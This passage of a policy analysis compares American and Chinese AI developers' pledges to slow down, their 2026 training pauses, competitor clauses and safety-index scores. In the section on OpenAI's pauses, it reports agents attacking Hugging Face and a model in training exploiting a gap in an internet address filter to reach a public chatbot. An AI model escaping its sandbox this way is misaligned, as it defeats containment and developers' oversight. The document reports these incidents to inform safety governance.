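A reciprocal deal would also need verification, and neither side has shown much interest in letting the other inspect its work. China relies on duties for developers, official standards, security assessments and outside testing, and has not proposed embedded evaluators. Trump has ruled out opening up American work. A Chinese company's promise not to publish a model's weights would be easier to check than a limit on training, because anyone could see whether the weights had been published. To check a training limit, inspectors would have to know what was running in data centres across China, and in the foreign ones where Chinese companies rent American chips.

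## What American developers promise about slowing down, and what they have done

No Chinese developer has promised to slow down regardless of what its rivals do, and supporters of racing criticize China for this. American developers once made promises close to that commitment, but by mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or withdrawn them, partly because of competition. Anthropic and OpenAI then stopped some of their work anyway, without waiting for anyone else.

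### The promise to stop

Anthropic made the clearest promise. In September 2023, in the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised to pause training more powerful models whenever it could not meet its own safety standards for them. It allowed an exception only for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 it widened the exception to cover cases where any frontier developer, including an ordinary competitor, passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards.

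Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026, ended the company's general promise to slow down. Anthropic now separates the precautions it will take alone from those it recommends to the whole industry, and it expects to delay development mainly when it believes it has a significant lead. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral promises made little sense while competitors were pressing ahead.

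OpenAI said in December 2023 that it would stop developing any model whose risk remained critical after safeguards. The second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, is looser. OpenAI will not deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. For a model with "Critical" capability, it also requires safeguards during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". The second version also introduced a competitor clause. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet new legal requirements and confirmed that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the basis of its own practice, but by August it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*.

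Google DeepMind wrote in May 2024 that if a model neared a dangerous threshold before safeguards were ready, it would pause development or deployment, or take other steps to stay below the threshold. In February 2025 it wrote that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. That same month, Meta promised to stop developing a model if it posed a critical risk that Meta could not reduce. But Meta counted a risk as critical only if the model would uniquely enable a catastrophe. A model would not meet that definition if a rival's model already enabled the same catastrophe, so Meta's promise in effect also depended on its competitors, though the definition did not mention them.

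The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reported in July that all four companies had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally as they approached their own red lines, and that some cited conditions that depended on competitors. Its expert reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". The institute has a strong view on pausing, since it organised the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, but the companies' own documents support the finding.

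The reviewers also found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without its executives' agreement. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders can reject the recommendations, subject to oversight by a board committee. The remaining promises therefore depend heavily on people who would be held responsible for any revenue lost by keeping them.

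### How a competitor clause works

OpenAI's clause applies when another frontier developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. Once OpenAI has rigorously confirmed this, it may lower its own safeguards in that area of risk if it judges that doing so would not meaningfully add to the overall danger. No outside body has to agree. OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

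The rival can be of any nationality, and the first one to trigger the clause would probably be American. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei thinks the leading American developers are usually at most a few months apart and seldom more than six to 12 months ahead of China. Another American company will therefore usually reach a new dangerous capability well before a Chinese one does. That American company may not be careful either. The Future of Life Institute found no procedure at xAI, now SpaceXAI, that tied crossing a danger threshold to a deployment decision. A company could therefore relax its safeguards because of a competitor in California and still describe the decision as a response to international competition.

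There is a reasonable case for such a clause. If one company already sells a model that gives useful instructions for making a biological weapon, a second company does little good by withholding the same instructions. The case is much weaker for loss of control, because a model that escapes is dangerous even if another has already escaped, and each poorly controlled model adds another chance of disaster. A clause that treats every kind of risk alike will be wrong for some of them, since the danger a second racer adds depends on the risk.

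OpenAI's requirement to stay above its rival's level of safety also protects less than it seems to, because it doesn't guarantee any particular level. If every developer had the same clause, each could lower its safety to just above that of the least careful one.

### A pause if everyone else pauses

In mid-2026, within days of each other, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development. Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause too. All three attached conditions. According to the Future of Life Institute, a pause would take effect only if several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on identical and verifiable terms. No company offered to go first or said what would trigger the pause, what would end it, or who would decide.

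The sceptical blog Tech Trenches called Anthropic's version a pledge that "never has to be kept", because at least one rival would always refuse. That is a little unfair, since a company that expects to lose by stopping alone may still sincerely want everyone to stop. This is the sensible position in the stag hunt described earlier, but a company could hold it and never slow down. If DeepSeek had published the same conditions, few people in Washington would have taken them as evidence that China was willing to slow down.

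In July, 1,171 people at frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. *Pacing the Frontier* said that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. The signatories included senior leaders, among them Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. By September, nearly 1,400 people had signed.

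The statement asks only for the ability to slow down, which probably made it easier to sign. It also leaves it to the government to act first. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Within about a month, OpenAI announced that it had stopped some of its training.

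### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI made that announcement on 18 August, after the pause had ended, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company had halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It did so because its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July and because it decided on 7 August that Astra, an upcoming model, might have Critical ability in cyberattacks. Immediately after the attack, OpenAI had also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any task where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It used the two-week pause to isolate its research systems, test them for weaknesses and extend its monitoring.

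Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and product work continued, while OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. Many tasks involving Astra also had to wait until OpenAI moved them to more secure systems. Experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the hack had probably cost $4 million to $15 million. That estimate excludes engineers and delayed research, which probably cost much more.

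The new monitoring may set OpenAI back more than the two weeks did. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. If that applied to all of OpenAI's computing, the conversion used earlier would put the loss at just under four weeks of progress. The actual loss must be smaller, because OpenAI monitors only some of its work this way. Still, OpenAI accepted a lasting expense without a promise from anyone else to do the same.

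Anthropic did not join the August pause. It told Axios that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might make a pause necessary (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). It may have been right about its models, but one would expect the same answer from a competitor that preferred to keep going. OpenAI held GPT-6 Astra back only briefly, putting it on sale at the start of September, about two weeks after the announcement.

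On 20 September another OpenAI model got onto the internet during training. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, the agent was supposed to find information about a person using an offline copy of the web. When its search tool returned irrelevant results, it found a gap in the internet address filter and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and all use of them with tools, until it had confirmed the repair and retested the system. It also abandoned training that model, even though the training process had correctly penalised the behaviour.

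OpenAI halted training for 11 days, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. It restarted on 1 October without live internet access, Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports. Agents now practise on stored web pages. OpenAI had kept a few connections open for purposes like logging, but its testing agents found weaknesses in almost all of those services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI has acknowledged that its new safety cases will slow releases, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

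The September pause was broader than the August one, and OpenAI stopped without a promise from any rival. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, later wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that the September pause had put the company at a real competitive disadvantage and that they did not know whether other developers kept to comparable standards. Under a strict version of the race argument, OpenAI should have kept going because of that uncertainty. But both pauses followed security failures that OpenAI could hardly ignore, so they do not necessarily show that the company thought AI was advancing too fast.

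### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's delay is closer to pacing because no incident forced it. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. He said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees are following, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller-scale research continues and will make up for some of the lost time.

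Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse. When it trains a model that advances the frontier, it now waits 14 days before using that model in research on more capable successors, though it may use it for safety work immediately. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin, and that Anthropic alone decides when it is satisfied. But the post accepts that the company did move something, because Anthropic told investors in its 26 October prospectus that it was delaying pretraining of a new model by more than a month, and a false statement there could bring legal trouble. Anthropic also warned in the prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress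 relative to competitors.

The delay is small compared with how much Anthropic's work has sped up. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, estimated in the autumn that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If Anthropic stopped everything for six weeks and worked at the doubled speed for the other 46 weeks of the year, it would still make about 77% more progress than at the old speed. Amodei has reduced the rate of acceleration a little, but the company is still some way from slowing to a pace at which safety research can catch up.

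### Evaluators inside the companies

METR could make that estimate because Anthropic had let its researchers examine internal data and interview staff. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October, Anthropic said it had given six METR researchers access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

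On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes Apollo's terms in the most detail. A six-person Apollo team will work inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. OpenAI will give the team unreleased models, training data and records from its monitoring systems.

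Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but cannot request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may use what employees say in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

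Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise in September to match Anthropic's employee-level access. OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling a later agreement between AI companies and the White House and does not mention Altman's promise. Four months of access with an agreed set of questions is different from continuing access to whatever an evaluator finds worrying. The programme could grow into the broader kind. Few companies in any industry let outsiders see this much.

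The companies still decide whether to stop, but evaluators could answer the objection that outsiders can't tell whether a company has paused. An evaluator with access to training records could confirm when a run began and whether a company had moved the work elsewhere. That would make one American company's restraint more credible to another. It would be less convincing to the Chinese government, which would have to trust evaluators the American companies had chosen.

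### Launches, money and the charge of self-interest

The companies kept releasing new models throughout. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first pacing essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Google launched four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, which Amodei wants the law to slow.

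Anthropic raised $81 billion in its stock market offering, and it had already committed far more than that to computing. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the six-week delay. Funds that track the MSCI indexes had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay, but it does suggest that they didn't expect it to do much damage. OpenAI, by contrast, said in September that it would not go public this year while it worked on safety, the Associated Press reported. Postponing a listing doesn't slow research directly, but it leaves less money for chips.

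David Sacks had already dismissed the September proposals as regulatory capture, an attempt by large companies to get rules that would protect them from competition. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, made the same charge after Amodei's November essay. He argued that rules for frontier developers would favor companies that can afford large legal teams, and that these companies would help write the rules and then use them to keep others out. He also complained that Amodei had a plan for aligning AI but not for aligning the officials who would control it.

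The risk is real, and a company can sincerely fear AI and still write rules that suit itself. But a wish to hinder competitors doesn't explain some of Anthropic's behaviour well. A company with only that motive would have little reason to delay its own training before any law required it. A compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days wouldn't obviously favour Anthropic either. Claude writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic adds to its systems, so the company has a lot to lose from a rule that keeps its newest models out of research. The objection about officials would still apply even if Anthropic's motives were perfect.

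### What one company's pause costs the country

A pause by one company sets the United States back less than it sets back the company. Suppose Anthropic is one month ahead of OpenAI and stops all work for six weeks. OpenAI catches up after a month and then takes the lead, so the American frontier is only one month behind where it would have been. If Anthropic had been level with OpenAI or behind it, the country's lead over China would not have changed. In general, the country's delay cannot exceed the pausing company's lead over its nearest American competitor, as long as that competitor keeps working.

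The pauses of 2026 are therefore fairly good evidence that a company will risk losing ground to other American companies. Six weeks could be half of a three-month lead over a domestic rival but is only about a fifth of a seven-month lead over China. Anthropic seems to have taken a larger risk of this kind earlier in the year. Amodei wrote in October that it had held back Mythos from February to June and had probably given up a large part of a lead of several months. Anthropic delayed only the release, so it could keep using and improving the model.

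None of these measures tested whether American developers would give up part of the national lead. A real test would be for all the leading companies to slow down together for several months. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", and his first reason is that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That promise does not depend on what competitors do, but Anthropic would decide when it applied.

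He also has a reason for staying ahead that does not involve China. He thinks a company can encourage others to adopt safer practices by setting an example, and that this works better when the company is ahead, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), that Anthropic is still racing for capability in order to lead on safety.

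Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants a much greater slowdown. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead would allow. They would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China proved determined to race regardless, they would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

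Their plan depends on a pause that China would notice. The advisers at the Hong Kong forum had little reason to be impressed by what Anthropic and OpenAI had done, since other American companies had not paused and the American lead over China had barely changed.

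## Safety pledges compared across countries

Before the large American developers weakened their own promises to stop, they made a similar promise jointly with companies from five other countries, including China. On 21 May 2024, at the start of an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. A Chinese industry body launched its own commitments seven months later. The two texts show what developers in each country were willing to put in writing. Anyone can check whether the companies kept one of the Seoul promises, which was to publish a safety framework.

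### What the Seoul signatories promised

Nine of the original 16 companies were American, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the others as Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu, now Z.ai, from China. The Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025, when the regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported a jump in Chinese signatories. The American companies Nvidia and Magic also joined, bringing the total to 20 signatories, of which 11 were American and three Chinese.

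Each company promised to assess the risks of its most capable models before deploying them and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It also promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it would keep risks below them, and say what it would do if a model reached one. It promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep risks below the thresholds. It would publish a safety framework covering all this by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

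*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in full by AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, lets each company set its own thresholds, with advice from "trusted actors" such as its home government. A company may also change its approach as the science develops if it explains the change publicly. But no provision excuses a company because a rival has gone ahead without safeguards. The competitor clauses that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted in 2025 are therefore hard to reconcile with the commitments both had signed, unless the clauses count as an explained change of approach.

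### The Chinese commitments

On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies endorsed the AI Industry Alliance's AI Safety Commitments. The alliance has close ties to the industry ministry's think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). The signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and ByteDance. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI also signed, so all three have now made both pledges. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) called the commitments the strongest collective position on safety that Chinese industry had yet taken.

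Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, compared the two texts and found some identical wording. He thinks Seoul directly inspired the Chinese version. Both include red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. The main clauses compare like this:

| Clause | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
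| Tests before release, including red-teaming | Yes | Yes |
| Risk assessment throughout a model's life | Yes | Yes |
| Staff and resources for safety | Yes | Yes, in a dedicated team |
| Transparency to outsiders | Yes | Yes |
| Security | Mainly for unreleased model weights | Broader, covering data, software and hardware |
| Safety measures for open-source projects | No | Yes |
| Thresholds for intolerable risk | Yes | No |
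| A published safety framework | Yes, by February 2025 | No |
| No development or deployment if risks stay too high | Yes | No |

The Chinese text lacks the clauses that could make a company stop. Signatories promise to take "timely measures for remediation" when they find a problem, but not to withhold the model if those measures fail. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show that it was embracing AI, after its crackdown on technology companies during the Covid years. The Chinese text's open-source clause, however, has no equivalent in the Seoul text, and it matters more in China, where most leading models are open-weight.

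The Chinese pledge also has a body to follow it up, CAICT, while the Seoul text names none. CAICT asked signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they had organised their safety teams and what data they used to evaluate models. It cited OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks as examples of how to assess risk. Because the reports were to go to CAICT, outsiders cannot easily count how many companies complied. Pledges from this alliance can also lead to regulation. According to Singer, the alliance's working groups made recommendations in 2019 and 2020 that became the foundation of Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

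Singer hoped in January 2025 that the Chinese pledge would lead more companies to join the Seoul list, because China often launches a domestic initiative shortly before it signs an international one. MiniMax and 01.AI joined within two weeks, but DeepSeek and Alibaba never did.

A second round followed in July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, this time under the China AI Safety and Development Association. Under the new text, companies were to strengthen their assessment of how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields", which may refer to catastrophic misuse. Five companies that had not signed in December joined. DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent", as AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* put it.

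Whether a developer signed doesn't reveal much about its conduct. DeepSeek did not sign, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that DeepSeek has tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and to carry out cyberattacks, though it has not published the results. The paper also cites a Concordia AI survey in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published any results of risk evaluations.

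### Who published a framework

None of the three Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments had published a safety framework by the end of 2025, Zhang and colleagues found. Neither had five of the other 17. METR keeps a public list, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which gives this breakdown by country:

| Country | Published a framework | Had not published one |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection AI |
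| China | None | Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI |
| South Korea | Naver | Samsung |
| United Arab Emirates | G42 | Technology Innovation Institute |
| Canada | Cohere | None |
| France | None | Mistral |

IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but neither counts here as a framework for severe risks. Most of the companies that kept the promise did so by about the deadline. An earlier version of METR's list had 11 of the 12 companies, all but Nvidia.

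Little had changed by mid-2026. The Future of Life Institute, using evidence up to 3 June, still found no framework from Zhipu or Mistral. Since then, the closest thing to a new Chinese framework has been a December policy on withholding dangerous weights from DeepSeek, which never signed the Seoul commitments. The policy covers only releases and judges danger partly by what competitors' models can do, whereas Seoul signatories are meant to set a level of risk that would be intolerable in itself.

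Counting published frameworks is also a lenient test of compliance. xAI passes it, even though the Seoul text calls for "explicit processes" and xAI appears to have none linking its thresholds to deployment. The Future of Life Institute rated Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as substantially implemented, and OpenAI's, Google DeepMind's and xAI's as still in progress. It based Anthropic's rating on the company's own survey answers.

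Zhipu (Z.ai) does have safety procedures, but they mostly address other dangers. Its *Environmental, Social and Governance Report* (2026), the first since it listed in Hong Kong, describes an ethics committee that reviews models before development and again before launch, a database of more than 500,000 sensitive terms, a team that tests the company's systems by attacking them, and round-the-clock monitoring of public opinion. The company's "red lines" are forbidden uses, such as lethal autonomous weapons and surveillance that violates citizens' privacy, whereas a red line in the Seoul sense is a capability that would make a model too dangerous regardless of the customer's intent.

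These procedures fit what Chinese regulators ask for. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that leading Chinese developers generally treat safety as a matter of compliance, while the authorities concentrate on information security and political content. Several people its researchers spoke to argued that American chip restrictions make matters worse by leaving Chinese companies less compute for testing. That may be true of compute-intensive evaluations, but companies can write down their thresholds without more chips. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute called leaving everything to government guidance "complete passivity". Zhang and colleagues instead want Chinese regulators to require frameworks, reasonably assuming that companies used to complying would then write them.

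### The Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework

The nearest Chinese equivalent to the American frameworks is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published with Concordia AI in July 2025. It has two kinds of threshold. A yellow line is an early warning, and a developer whose model approaches one should add protection and oversight before going further. A red line marks an unacceptable risk, and crossing one can lead to limits on further development or release.

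The framework sets detailed thresholds for cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. One biological red line, for example, is making it easier for people to acquire and spread harmful biological agents, and the laboratory recommends specific sets of test questions to measure how close a model is to that line. Under the framework, developers should predict a model's capabilities before training, based on how earlier models improved with scale, then test the model before release and keep monitoring it afterwards.

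The laboratory has also applied the framework. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a technical report whose version 1.5 was published in February 2026, assesses the frontier risks of AI models. So at least one important Chinese institution accepts the structure of thresholds and responses that the December 2024 pledge left out, which makes it hard to argue that the idea is foreign to Chinese AI safety. But the laboratory's framework is an example for other developers to adopt. It does not bind DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot, the companies Americans have in mind when they talk about a race.

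### How well American companies kept an earlier pledge

The Seoul record makes American companies look fairly reliable, but an older pledge shows how much they differ. In July 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The commitments covered red-teaming, sharing information about risks, securing model weights, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, labelling AI-generated content, public reporting, research on risks to society, and using AI to address large social problems. Nearly all the signatories were American, though Canada's Cohere and Britain's Stability AI also signed.

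In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken word for word from the pledge. They gave each of the 16 companies a point for every indicator that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

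Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of them, including Meta, scored zero. This commitment matters to the race argument because a rival that steals the best model's weights no longer has to catch up. A company that says it must move fast to stay ahead of China therefore has strong reason to put this commitment first.

A zero in the study means only that the researchers found no public evidence. Companies had promised public reporting under only one of the eight commitments, and they have good reasons not to describe their defences in detail. Some signatories develop few models of their own, so they have few weights to protect. Apple signed less than six months before the study ended. The scores still follow a pattern. The six highest, all at least 60%, belonged to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, the members of an industry body called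 the Frontier Model Forum. Early signatories also tended to score higher than late ones.

The study cannot show whether American companies keep promises better than Chinese ones, because no Chinese company made the promises it examined. It attributes part of the problem to the design of the pledge. The wording was often vague, and the White House set up no way to monitor what companies did. The July 2023 text also applied only to models more powerful than any then released, so a company could sign it without promising anything about the products it was already selling.

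### Europe's code and developers elsewhere

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that don't sign must show compliance some other way. Signing is therefore partly a legal convenience, which makes it weaker evidence of goodwill than signing the Seoul list.

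Among American companies, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the full General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright, and Meta declined to sign. Among European developers, Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha signed. The Future of Life Institute found no public position on the code from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Zhipu or Alibaba.

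Meta refused to sign the European code but published a safety framework under the Seoul commitments, so its refusal is weak evidence of its attitude to such frameworks. Mistral signed the code, whose safety chapter calls for developers of the most capable models to write a framework, but it had not published the one it promised in Seoul. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has called warnings about extreme risks "distraction tactics" and thinks large companies use them to win rules that shut out smaller competitors. Cohere, Naver and G42, also smaller developers, all published frameworks. Cohere did so even though its chief executive had said in Seoul that developers should put the most likely problems first, mentioning disinformation and data security.

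The same divisions appear in a reporting scheme that the G7 countries launched in February 2025. Developers answer a long questionnaire about their safety practices, and the OECD publishes the answers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind took part. Meta, xAI and Mistral did not, although all three are based in G7 countries.

### Nationality or company

A developer's nationality largely determines which pledge it signs. Singer found that by January 2025, most of the companies building powerful generative models had signed either the Seoul pledge or the Chinese one. American and Chinese developers therefore differed little in whether they had signed a pledge, but the Chinese pledge committed companies to less.

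Nationality also predicts who published a framework. Nine of the 11 American signatories did, compared with none of the three Chinese ones and three of the six from other countries. If the eight that didn't publish were a random draw from the 20 signatories, they would include all three Chinese companies only about 5% of the time. Three companies are too few to be conclusive, but the usual excuses for not publishing don't fit Zhipu well. Its models are closer to the frontier than Cohere's, and its chief executive said in Seoul that robust safety measures were "imperative". American law can't fully explain the difference either, since most of the American frameworks appeared before California began to require them in January 2026.

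Except on publication, safety commitments differ more by company than by country. OpenAI and Apple, both American, scored 70 percentage points apart on the White House commitments, and American developers disagreed with one another about the European code and the G7 scheme. In October 2025 Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. Zhipu was the only one of the nine companies assessed by the Future of Life Institute whose leadership had signed, although six employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI had also done so. Nationality alone would not have predicted that the head of a Chinese company would endorse a ban, or that his company would still not have published its thresholds two years after promising to.

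The promise that matters most to the race argument is the one not to develop a model whose risks the company cannot contain. The American advantage on this promise is smaller than a reader might infer from counting frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened their own versions of it. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI made the same promise in Seoul but had published no procedure for carrying it out. Developers in either country could therefore reasonably refuse to rely on the other's promises.

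## Safety practice compared within and between countries

Safety promises are only a rough guide to how careful developers are, so a fair comparison of countries also needs evidence of what developers do. The broadest evidence comes from the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute updates about twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence collected up to 3 June.

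The institute's staff gathered evidence, mostly from public documents, and sent each company a survey. The experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each area and then averaged the results for the six areas. An A is worth 4 points, a C 2 and an F 0.

| Company | Country | December 2025 | July 2026 |
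|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | United States | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | United States | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | China | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | United States | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | China | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | France | Not graded | 0.33 |

Even Anthropic's score is below a B. The experts graded companies against fixed standards, not against each other, so the low scores mean they found every company's precautions inadequate. DeepSeek and xAI each lost more than half a point between the two editions. Changes to the index may explain some of the drop, since the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military work, and one expert was new.

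### How much of the difference is national

The five American companies score an average of 1.78, and the three Chinese companies 0.74. Counting Google DeepMind as British would lower the American average only to 1.73. But xAI scores below two of the three Chinese companies, and the 2.01-point gap between Anthropic and xAI is nearly twice the gap between the national averages.

Differences within countries account for about 57% of the variance (a measure of spread) in these eight companies' scores, and differences between countries account for the other 43%. Nearly all the variation within countries comes from the American companies, since the three Chinese ones have similar scores. These percentages and the national averages are calculations from the published scores, not findings of the institute.

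The comparison describes eight companies, which are too few to support conclusions about American and Chinese developers in general. The institute chose them for their prominence and left out Moonshot, which has since released some of the strongest Chinese models. Excluding xAI raises the share of variance between countries to 74%, so whether the difference looks mostly national or mostly corporate depends on whether a reader treats xAI as an exception.

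The institute describes inadequate safety as a global rather than regional problem, pointing out that the three failing companies come from three different continents. However, the top four companies are all American-owned.

Assessing the race argument requires comparing individual companies as well as countries. If Anthropic slowed down and xAI took its place at the frontier, the leading company's safety score would fall by 2.01 points, compared with 1.78 if Z.ai took its place. Someone who opposes a slowdown because a less careful company might get ahead should therefore worry about some American companies too.

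The size of the national gap also depends on what the experts were grading. Converting their letter grades back into points gives these approximate averages:

| Area | American companies | Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| Safety frameworks | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Governance and accountability | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Information sharing | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| Existential safety | 0.7 | 0.0 |
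| Current harms | 1.5 | 1.4 |

The letter grades are rounded down, so the true averages are somewhat higher, but rounding can't explain the contrast between the first row and the last. Risk assessment covers the tests a company has run and published, and all three Chinese companies got an F in it. Current harms covers how models perform on other people's safety benchmarks, along with privacy, watermarking, military work and the company's record of incidents. The two countries scored almost the same in this category. Alibaba did better on the benchmarks than the experts expected, while xAI got an F, partly because of reports that Grok had produced sexual images of children.

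American companies may lose more points for incidents partly because they have more users and because American courts and newspapers expose more cases. Even so, the Chinese companies compare best in this area, which depends least on what they choose to publish.

Existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities, matters most to people who want a slowdown. No company scored above D+ in this category. Several experts thought Anthropic and OpenAI were rushing to build AI that improves itself, and that they might permanently lose control of it. The American leaders earned their small advantage mainly through research and support for outside researchers, not through a convincing plan. This evidence gives little reason to think a catastrophe would be unlikely if an American company built the most powerful AI.

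### Tests of the models themselves

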